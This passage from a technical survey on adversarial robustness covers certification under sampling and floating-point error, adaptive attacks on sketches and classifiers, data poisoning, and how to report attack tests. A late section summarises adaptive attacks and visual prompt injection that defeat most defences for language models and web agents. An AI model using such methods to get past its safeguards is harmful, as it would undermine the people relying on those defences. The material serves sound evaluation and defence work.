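The same accounting applies to repeated attempts on one image. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that someone who finds 100,000 copies insufficient cannot simply draw more and test again, because the first test has already used up the permitted failure probability. His remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with probability 1 − α. One construction updates the bound only when the number of copies reaches 2ᵏ, and allows that update a failure probability of

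α/(k(k + 1)).

For k = 1, 2, 3, ..., these amounts are α/2, α/6, α/12, ..., which add up to α. The certifier can then stop as soon as the result is clear, possibly after only 10 copies, or continue for as long as necessary.

### Weak random numbers and rounding

The smoothing theorem assumes true Gaussian noise and exact arithmetic, but computers provide neither. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) studied an attacker who tampers with the random-number generator but not the model. Small changes to the generator's output made certification overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The tampered generator still passed NIST's suggested randomness tests. Dahiya and colleagues want NIST to update its guidelines to account for machine learning.

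Rounding can produce false certificates even when the random numbers are good. Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of digits. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) presents a classifier for which the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around a point, although the smoothed classifier changes its answer at a distance of 0.8. In theory, the distributions of noisy inputs around two nearby points overlap heavily. On a computer, rounding leaves traces that can reveal which point the noise was added to, so f can respond differently to each.

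Voráček and Hein warn that a company could use such a classifier to pass a certification test on known images. They give a corrected procedure for inputs that take a limited set of values, such as pixels. It runs at almost the same speed and assumes only a source of fair coin tosses. For the ordinary classifiers they tested, it gave nearly the same certificates as the standard procedure, so they found no sign that rounding had seriously misstated those results.

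Certificates that involve no sampling have the same problem. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, used rounding errors to find violations of certified radii for linear classifiers and neural networks. They proposed interval arithmetic, which carries upper and lower limits through every calculation so that the final interval contains the exact result.

A cautious certificate can also fail. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives counterexamples to certificates that rely on a bound on how fast a network's scores can change. Such a certificate can fail when the rounding errors at x and x' together exceed the amount by which x passed the check plus the amount by which the check overestimated the change in the scores.

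Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that the usual fix bounds the wrong output. A verifier may correctly bound the network's output in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network's output depends on the precision and order of its operations. They built networks that detect this precision and order and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier tested. A certificate should therefore name the arithmetic and execution environment it covers.

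### What earlier answers reveal

An attacker can learn about random choices without seeing them. The clearest examples come from algorithms that summarise large amounts of data, which Woodruff and Zhou (2026) survey in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*.

One classic algorithm estimates the length of a vector x with 1,000 coordinates using only one stored number. It draws a secret sign, +1 or −1, for each coordinate, multiplies each coordinate by its sign, and stores the sum. The square of this sum equals the squared length of x on average, for any x fixed before the draw.

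Now suppose the attacker can change coordinates and see the estimate after each change. They start with x = 0 and add 1 to the first coordinate, which gives an estimate of 1. They then add 1 to the second. If its sign matches the first, the sum becomes 2 or −2 and the estimate rises to 4. If the signs differ, the estimate falls to 0, and the attacker undoes the change. After repeating this for the remaining coordinates, the attacker has about 500 ones, all with the same secret sign. The true squared length is 500, but the algorithm estimates 500², or 250,000.

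Random sampling fails in a similar way if the attacker sees which items the algorithm keeps. In an attack that Woodruff and Zhou describe, the attacker submits numbers between 0 and 1, starting with 0.5. Whenever the algorithm keeps a number, the attacker makes all later numbers larger than it, and whenever the algorithm discards one, the attacker makes all later numbers smaller. Every number kept is therefore smaller than every number discarded. If the algorithm keeps 100 of 10,000 numbers, they are the 100 smallest, and the sample median is far from the true median.

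Hardt and Woodruff prove that storing more numbers does not protect linear sketches, a large family of algorithms, from adaptive attackers. A linear sketch draws a secret matrix A with r rows and stores the r numbers in Ax instead of the n numbers in x. The attacker sends vectors and receives only the answers that the algorithm calculates from Ax. The algorithm has to distinguish vectors of length at most 1 from those of length at least B, and may answer either way in between. Unless r is within about log(nB) of n, the attacker can use a number of queries polynomial in r and B to find inputs on which the algorithm fails with constant probability.

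The attack works by learning which directions A can detect:

1. The attacker sends many random vectors and keeps those that the algorithm calls long. On average, these have slightly more of their length in the directions that A measures.
2. The attacker calculates the direction that the kept vectors have most in common. This lies almost entirely within the space that A measures.
3. The attacker removes that direction from future queries and repeats the process, for at most r rounds.
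4. Once almost nothing measurable is left, the algorithm can no longer reliably distinguish a long vector from a short one.

If the attacker knew the measured space exactly, they could send either the zero vector or a long vector that A maps to zero. Both produce the same stored numbers, so the defender couldn't tell them apart even with unlimited computing power. The attack runs in polynomial time, so no cryptographic assumption can protect these sketches the way signatures protected the classifiers of Garg and colleagues.

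### Limiting what the answers give away

The defender can restore the guarantee if its answers reveal little. Suppose items are only added, so the length of x never falls, and the algorithm rounds its answer to a power of two. A length that grows from 1 to a million then produces at most 21 different answers. In sketch switching, the defender prepares a separate sketch for each answer and moves to an unused one whenever the published answer changes. While the answer stays the same, the attacker learns nothing new and could have planned the next inputs in advance, so the per-input guarantee for the current sketch still applies.

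Another method uses differential privacy, which adds noise to answers so that they reveal little about any single part of a secret database. Here the secret is the algorithm's own randomness. According to Woodruff and Zhou, this gave a quadratic saving in memory over the earlier methods. The number of answers still matters. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) shows that CountSketch, a popular sketch for finding the largest entries of a vector, fails after about as many queries as its size. The paper's modified version withstands a number of queries that grows with the square of its size.

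Hardt and Woodruff's limit applies to algorithms that calculate every answer from Ax, and later work avoids it with other designs. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) gives an algorithm that estimates squared length to within a factor of 1 ± ε when an adaptive attacker may add and remove items. For streams of polynomial length, its memory is polynomial in 1/ε and log n. *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a family of related statistics, including the number of distinct items.

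All these attackers see only the algorithm's answers. Woodruff and Zhou report that estimating length generally requires memory proportional to n when the attacker can also read the algorithm's memory and random bits, although cryptography makes some tasks possible if the attacker has limited computing power.

### How many queries an attack on a classifier needs

A definition may hide the training sample from the attacker. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2021) considers an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning algorithm, but not the sample or the learner's random bits. The attacker queries the classifier for labels and then, without further access, produces an attack map for all inputs. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker, with probability 0.99, cause at least half the errors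 that full knowledge of the classifier would allow. If the learner is deterministic, an attacker who knew the sample could rerun it and would need no queries.

The lower bound on queries comes from counting. A deterministic attacker that receives q yes-or-no answers can produce at most 2^q different attack maps, one for each possible sequence of answers. If any given map works against at most one in 2^100 of the classifiers that training might produce, the attacker needs about 100 queries to succeed almost every time. A learner whose errors fall in unpredictable places is therefore harder to attack with few queries.

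Głuch and Urbanke apply this to the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. In their task, the two labels occupy parallel line segments, and where the errors fall along them depends on the nearby training examples. The attacker learns almost nothing about distant places from an answer in one place, so the number of queries it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. For a simple type of neural network trained to separate two concentric spheres, the lower bound on queries is proportional to the dimension of the data.

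Both tasks are synthetic, and a bound of this size may not deter an attacker. If the training set has 50,000 examples, an attacker may be able to make a similar number of queries. The definition also requires a map that works across the whole distribution, while fooling the classifier on one image can be much easier, as the line-drawing attack of Gilmer and colleagues showed.

### Attackers who corrupt the training data

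When the attacker acts before training, the relevant random choice is the sample. Suppose the learner asks for n independent examples from a distribution D, and the attacker may corrupt a fraction η of them. An adaptive attacker sees the sample and then chooses up to ηn examples to replace. An oblivious attacker must replace D with a new distribution before the draw, and the learner receives n independent examples from the new distribution. This distribution must be close enough to D that changing a fraction η of the draws from D could turn them into draws from the new distribution.

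Seeing the sample can make an attacker much more powerful. Suppose a learner draws 1,000 values to find out whether there are 10,000 equally likely values or a million. About 50 pairs of draws match if there are 10,000 values, but usually at most one pair matches if there are a million. An adaptive attacker who may delete 5% of the sample can remove one member of each matching pair, which makes 10,000 values look like a million. An oblivious attacker can only make some values rarer before the learner draws the sample, which concentrates the draws on fewer values and leaves at least as many matches as without the attack.

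The learner can defend itself by collecting a million draws and using a random 1,000 of them. With 10,000 possible values, each appears about 100 times in the million draws. Deleting 5% of the draws leaves about 95 copies of each value, and the attacker can't tell which draws the learner will use, so the random 1,000 again contain about 50 matching pairs.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that this works in general. Take any algorithm that uses n examples, and let d be the largest number of values, including the original, that the attacker may turn an example into. If the learner collects

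m = O(n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴)

examples and runs the algorithm on a random n of them, an adaptive attacker can do about as much as an oblivious attacker could against the original algorithm. More precisely, for any yes-or-no test of the output, the highest probability of a "yes" that each attacker can achieve differs by at most ε. Deletion, addition, relabelling and replacement are all covered. Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping a data set private adds little robustness compared with publishing it.

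"Equivalent" here allows for a polynomially larger sample, which can be very large. For n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and an attacker who can only delete, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ examples, ignoring the unspecified constant. Some polynomial increase is unavoidable. For the problem of counting values, Blanc and Valiant prove that the required sample grows from about √N to about N, where N is the largest possible number of values.

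### When seeing the sample makes learning impossible

Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, report a result that seems to contradict this equivalence. Their learner has to estimate an unknown distribution in a known class from examples drawn from it. Under attack, its error must come close to a constant multiple of η. The table shows whether every class learnable from clean data remains learnable under each kind of attack.

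| What the attacker does | Commits before the sample | Sees the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes examples | Not always | Not always |
| Adds examples | Always | Not always |

The "always" comes from earlier work by Ben-David and others. The entry for an adaptive attacker who adds examples comes from Lechner and colleagues. They construct a class that a learner can learn when an oblivious attacker adds examples, but that no learner can learn, with any finite sample size, when the attacker sees the sample first.

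Their attacker reverses a deletion attack. Suppose that deleting telltale examples makes samples from a distribution q look like samples from p. An attacker can then add such examples to samples from p to make them look like samples from q. If p and q are far apart, the learner's estimate must be badly wrong for at least one of them. A single attack strategy of this kind works against every learner for the class.

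The two theorems can both hold because they allow different numbers of possible examples. In Blanc and Valiant's formula, the sample size grows with ln d. An attacker who adds examples may choose any value in the domain, so d grows with the size of the domain. Lechner and colleagues use distributions whose support has no size limit, so no finite m is large enough for the whole class. For deletion, d is 2 for any domain, because the attacker can only keep or remove each example. The equivalence therefore holds even on infinite domains, so the table shows no difference between the two attackers who delete.

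In practice, inputs have finite precision, so ln d is finite and often fairly small. An input with 1,000 coordinates of 32 bits each has d = 2^32,000 possible values, so ln d is about 22,000. Lechner and colleagues describe their problem as somewhat contrived, and their result is a reason for caution about theorems for unlimited domains. With a real data set, the n⁴ in the formula is more likely to be an obstacle than ln d.

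### Harm from correctly labelled examples

An attacker who sees the sample can do harm even without adding false labels. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an attacker who sees n clean examples and adds more, all correctly labeled. The learner must then classify new inputs from the original distribution. For a class of rules with VC dimension d (the measure of a class's richness used in the backdoor game), the best possible expected error on clean data is proportional to d/n.

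One algorithm that achieves this rate, the one-inclusion graph, relies on symmetry. A new input comes from the same distribution as the n training inputs, so it is equally likely to be any one of the n + 1. The algorithm is designed to make few errors when each of these inputs is left out in turn and predicted from the rest. An attacker who adds examples after seeing the sample breaks this symmetry. Larsen and colleagues give a case with d = 1 and n added examples where the expected error is 1/4, however large n is. If the attacker must choose the examples before the sample is drawn, the algorithm keeps its original rate.

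Other algorithms that achieve the best rate train several classifiers on parts of the data and take a majority vote. An adaptive attacker can raise their error to the order of (d/n) log(n/d), in some cases by adding only a constant number of examples.

Choosing any rule in the class that fits all the data does no worse than that, however many examples the attacker adds. The correct rule always fits, because every label is correct. A rule with a high error on the original distribution will probably misclassify at least one of the n clean examples, which the attacker cannot remove. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the extra logarithmic factor is about 7, ignoring constants.

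Nobody yet knows whether another algorithm can avoid this logarithmic factor when the attacker sees the sample. Blanc and Valiant's subsampling does not answer this question, because it requires a polynomially larger sample, an increase far greater than the factor it would remove.

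## Testing a claim with attacks and certificates

Testers cannot check every member of every perturbation set of a large classifier, so they use attacks and certificates to bound the existential risk of error. An attack that finds a harmful x' in B(x, ε) proves that x counts towards the risk, so successful attacks give a lower bound. A certificate proves that no member of B(x, ε) changes the prediction. If that prediction is correct, x does not count towards the risk, so certificates give an upper bound.

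Suppose a tester has 1,000 inputs. Attacks break 420 of them, certificates cover 450 others, and 130 stay undecided. The existential risk on this set is between 42%, the share of inputs that attacks broke, and 55%, the share without a certificate. A developer who ran only the attacks could advertise a robust accuracy of 58%, while one who ran only the verifier would report 45% for the same classifier.

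### Reading the two bounds

Inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack belong among the 420, even if a verifier certifies them, because the attacker can succeed by leaving them unchanged. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate proves only that a prediction is stable, so a classifier that is confidently wrong about x may have a valid certificate for the wrong answer. They therefore count an input towards certified accuracy only if the prediction is also correct.

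A successful attack and a certificate of robustness cannot both be valid for the same correctly classified input. If an attack succeeds on a certified input, either the attack exceeded its budget or the certificate is false, perhaps because of rounding. Checking for such inputs is an easy way to test both programs.

Readers can check the 420 by measuring the distance from x to x' and running the classifier. To accept the 450, they have to trust the proof method and the software that implements it. Smoothing certificates also have a small probability of error.

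A complete verifier, which returns either a proof or a counterexample, could settle the other 130. But this can take too long for large networks, so testers use incomplete verifiers, which may return "unknown". An undecided input may be safe but hard to certify, or vulnerable in a way the attacks missed. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are independent. A network may be very hard to fool without there being any way to prove it, while a linear classifier is easy to certify even if tiny changes fool it.

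Attacks found harmful perturbations for 420 inputs, so an attacker with the same knowledge and computing power can succeed on at least 42% of the set. The objection that harmful perturbations may exist but be too hard to find can therefore apply only to the 130 undecided inputs.

The lower bound also holds for stronger attackers, and the upper bound for weaker ones, such as those limited to one shared perturbation.

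These figures describe only the 1,000 inputs tested. If those inputs are a random sample that the developer did not use in training or tuning, each limit has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. The risk for the whole distribution then lies roughly between 39% and 58%.

### One attack for all inputs, or the best for each

Testers usually run several attacks and have to combine the results. Suppose that on another set of 1,000 inputs, attack A breaks inputs 1 to 400 and attack B breaks inputs 301 to 600. A is the better single attack, with a success rate of 40%. Choosing the better attack for each input gives a success rate of 60%, because together the attacks break inputs 1 to 600.

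This is the same difference as between the fixed-perturbation risk and the existential risk, but with whole attacks in place of perturbations. Attack A may use a different perturbation on every input, so even the 40% can come from an input-dependent attacker.

For a claim about existential risk, 60% is the right score because each of the 600 inputs has a harmful perturbation, no matter which method found it.

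A single real attacker can also achieve the 60% success rate if it can check which attempt worked. With a copy of the classifier or query access to it, the attacker can run A, look at the answer, and run B if A failed. An attacker who may submit only one input, and can't test it beforehand, has to choose an attack without knowing whether it will work. Always using A succeeds 40% of the time and tossing a coin between A and B succeeds 35% of the time, unless the attacker can tell from the input which attack will work.

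Per-input scoring needs more care when the system's answers are random. Suppose a system fails 10% of the time, whatever the attacker sends. A tester who makes ten attempts per input and keeps the best will record a failure on about 65% of inputs (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the tester then submits each successful attempt once more, only about 10% of them will succeed again. The 65% rate is correct for an attacker who gets ten tries at the deployed system, and the 10% rate is correct for an attacker who gets one.

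### Standard suites and the ensemble bound

Several experiments described earlier used AutoAttack, a collection of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) assembled in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. The attacks have fixed settings, so users have nothing to tune. Three use the classifier's gradient, which shows how small changes to the input affect the loss, and the fourth needs only the classifier's outputs. AutoAttack uses the best attack for each input, so an input counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein chose this rule because attacks with similar scores may succeed on different inputs, and because an attack that works well on most classifiers can fail badly on a particular one.

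The gap between the two scoring rules is often much smaller than in the example with A and B. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports the accuracy of a defended CIFAR-10 network under four common attacks. Accuracy was 51.07% under the strongest single attack and 49.73% when an image counted as broken if any of the four succeeded, so the other three attacks broke few images that the strongest one missed. AutoAttack lowered accuracy further, to 48.10%.

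Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, looked for a single attack that is always best. They took known attacks apart, recombined the components into 576 attacks, and tested these on seven data sets. No attack was best at every budget, where a budget can include computing time as well as distance. To compare attacks, they defined the Pareto Ensemble Attack, which uses whichever attack leaves the lowest accuracy over the whole data set at each budget.

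Sheatsley and colleagues describe this ensemble as an upper bound on attack performance, but it bounds only attackers who use one attack from the collection on all inputs at a given budget. With A and B it scores 40%, because it does not combine A's successes with B's. An attacker who chooses per input can score higher with the same two attacks, and the existential attacker isn't restricted to the collection. Sheatsley and colleagues note that they define an optimal attack relative to the attacks considered and that their definition does not involve certificates.

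Their rankings also show why a set of attacks chosen on undefended networks may be a poor test of defended ones. In one comparison on MNIST with ℓ2 budgets, the ten best attacks against an undefended network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against a network trained to resist attacks.

A better suite of attacks can lower a network's tested accuracy without changing the network. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, built suites automatically by repeatedly adding whichever attack brought the largest improvement per step of computation. They tested 45 leading defences from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. For 29 of them, the new suites gave a stronger evaluation than the best previously known.

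### Defences that passed until someone fitted the test to them

In an adaptive evaluation, the tester studies a new defence and then designs the attack around how it works, which is impossible with a fixed suite of attacks.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network, and none offered certificates. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradients that are missing, random or numerically useless. Attacks that follow the gradient therefore failed to find harmful perturbations that still existed.

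Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of the seven defences that obfuscated gradients, and defeated six completely and one partially. Without the additional adversarial training recommended for some of them, five had accuracy of at most 5% under attack, one had 9%, and the partially defeated one had 55%. The other two defences both used forms of adversarial training. The better known of these classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, and the attacks did not refute its published claims.

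Some of the defences made random choices when classifying. The attacker in these tests knew how the defence made these choices but not their outcomes, and so averaged the gradient over many simulated draws.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a test is too weak. With an unlimited budget, an attacker can replace the input with anything, so an attack that fails on some inputs is not working properly. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so if an outsider's attack does better, the full-access attack is too weak. And if random guessing within the budget finds harmful inputs that a gradient-based attack missed, the gradient is probably misleading. A tester can run these checks without inventing a new attack, but passing them does not prove the test was strong enough.

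After this, researchers began to test their own defences adaptively. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They studied thirteen recent defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences. Almost all came with an adaptive evaluation, but the team circumvented all thirteen and in most cases reduced accuracy to that of an undefended network.

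The developers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without considering what the new defence would require. Others maximized a quantity that did not reliably indicate whether an attack had succeeded, so even a perfect search could have ended at an input that did not fool the model. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known tools, but no single strategy would have defeated every defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

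All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested failed, which shows that a developer's own adaptive test, even one that peer reviewers accepted, was weak evidence of robustness. They chose the defences before knowing the results and reported every one, but they chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the count doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general.

These failures follow from the asymmetry between the two bounds. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim for an input, but a failed attack rules out only the perturbations it tried. Certified defences avoid this problem for the inputs they cover.

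### Image benchmarks in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles the tested accuracy of 186 defended networks from RobustBench, the newest from 2024. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best results so far under the ℓ2 norm for certificates that involve no sampling. The table gives the highest figures from each paper. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Images | Budget | Evidence | Accuracy |
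|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | AutoAttack | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 62.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 (0.14) | Certificate | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 72/255 (0.28) | Certificate | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 (0.42) | Certificate | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 (0.14) | Certificate | 41.2% |
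| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Certificate | 22.4% |

The certified figures rely on a limit on how fast the label scores can change, as in the network of Leino and colleagues. Here no layer increases the distance between two inputs, so if the highest score leads the next by m, the prediction cannot change within a distance of m/√2 from the input. A single run of the network gives both the prediction and the certificate. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names this approach and randomized smoothing as the best current methods for certifying robustness to ℓ2 changes.

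The figures 55.8% and 87.28% belong to different networks and different budgets, so they don't give a range for CIFAR-10. A range needs both bounds for the same network. We can get one for the networks of Hu and colleagues without running an attack, because ordinary error is a lower bound on existential risk. Their CIFAR-10 network classifies 92.7% of unaltered images correctly and has certificates for 55.8% at 108/255, so its existential risk on the test set lies between 7.3% and 44.2%. On ImageNet with a radius of 1, ordinary accuracy is 41.0%, which puts the risk between 59.0% and 77.6%. Strong attacks on these networks would raise the lower limits.

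For the CIFAR-10 network that scores 75.28%, the test establishes only that the risk is at least 24.72%. The network uses MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in internal features. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an attack tailored to this method. On a smaller network, the attack lowered accuracy more than a standard attack did, although the network was still more robust than it was without MeanSparse. AutoAttack is not tailored to MeanSparse, so the leaderboard figure may be too high.

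The two kinds of evidence also cover changes of very different sizes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits changes of up to 1.74 in Euclidean length. That is about four times the largest radius at which Hu and colleagues report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, a common size for ImageNet networks, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 permits changes of up to about 6.1, compared with the certified radius of 1.

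Certificates are improving as networks grow. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 14.2% to 22.4% with a network of two billion parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are hard to certify because a standard attention layer can magnify a small change without limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at comparable radii.

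Robustness also tends to reduce ordinary accuracy. The best defended CIFAR-10 network tested gets 93.6% of unaltered images right, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended network. Bunzel also compared defended networks with undefended ones of the same or similar design, and found average losses ranging from 3.5 percentage points for CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 changes to 17.5 for CIFAR-100. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which concerns systems that process both images and text, concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scale, proof and practical robustness.

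### Language models and web agents

Attacks on language models also succeed more often when testers adapt them to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences with adaptive attacks and measured success rates above 90% for most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. The adaptive attackers also had much more computing power than those in many of the original tests, so the rise reflects a larger search as well as better knowledge of the defence.

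In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran fixed and adaptive tests on the same defences for AI agents that use websites. The average failure rates for the two types of agent were about 81% and 78% in the fixed tests, and about 92% for both in the adaptive tests.

These averages combine increases of very different sizes. Most of the defences already failed at least 87% of the time in the fixed test, so their failure rates had little room to rise. The defence with the lowest failure rates in the fixed test had the largest increases, from 15.9% to 80.6% on one type of agent and from 24.3% to 78.3% on the other. An adaptive test is therefore most needed when a defence has a low failure rate in a fixed test. All the agents in this comparison ran on one small open-weight model, so these rates may not apply to agents built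 on stronger models.

### What a test report must state

A report has to describe the attacker's knowledge, including what access the attacker had to the model. Having access to the model is different from knowing how the defence works, and a tester may not use that knowledge even when the attacker is assumed to have it. For example, an attack with full access to the network may have been designed for a different defence.

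The budget covers the size of the permitted change and the amount of computation. In a 2019 checklist, as summarized in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), Carlini and others ask testers to use several different kinds of attack and to confirm that each has converged, meaning that more steps no longer help. If an attack's success is still rising when the computation runs out, the result depends on the tester's computing limit as well as on the strength of the defence. Nasr and colleagues would not count a defence as computationally secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could defeat it in a day.

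The number of tries should include both the search and the final measurement. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds of search for each web page, then measured the selected version in three new runs. Using new runs prevents a lucky search result from counting as a reliable attack.

The scoring rule specifies whether the figure is for the best single attack or the best attack on each input, and how abstentions and alarms are treated. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, count a failure only if it happens before the defence raises an alarm. The rule must also specify which inputs and attacks the score includes. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Its reported accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on the leaderboard, so two defences whose scores differ by that much may be equally robust.

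An adequate report on the 1,000 inputs from the start of this section might read, with the attack details invented: "The attacker has the network's weights and a full description of the defence, and may change each pixel by up to 8/255. We ran five attacks, two of them designed for this defence, with 1,000 steps and ten random starting points each. We broke 420 of 1,000 randomly chosen test images, counting an image as broken if any attempt succeeded and treating abstentions as errors. A verifier certified the correct answer for another 450 under the same pixel limit, and 130 remain undecided."
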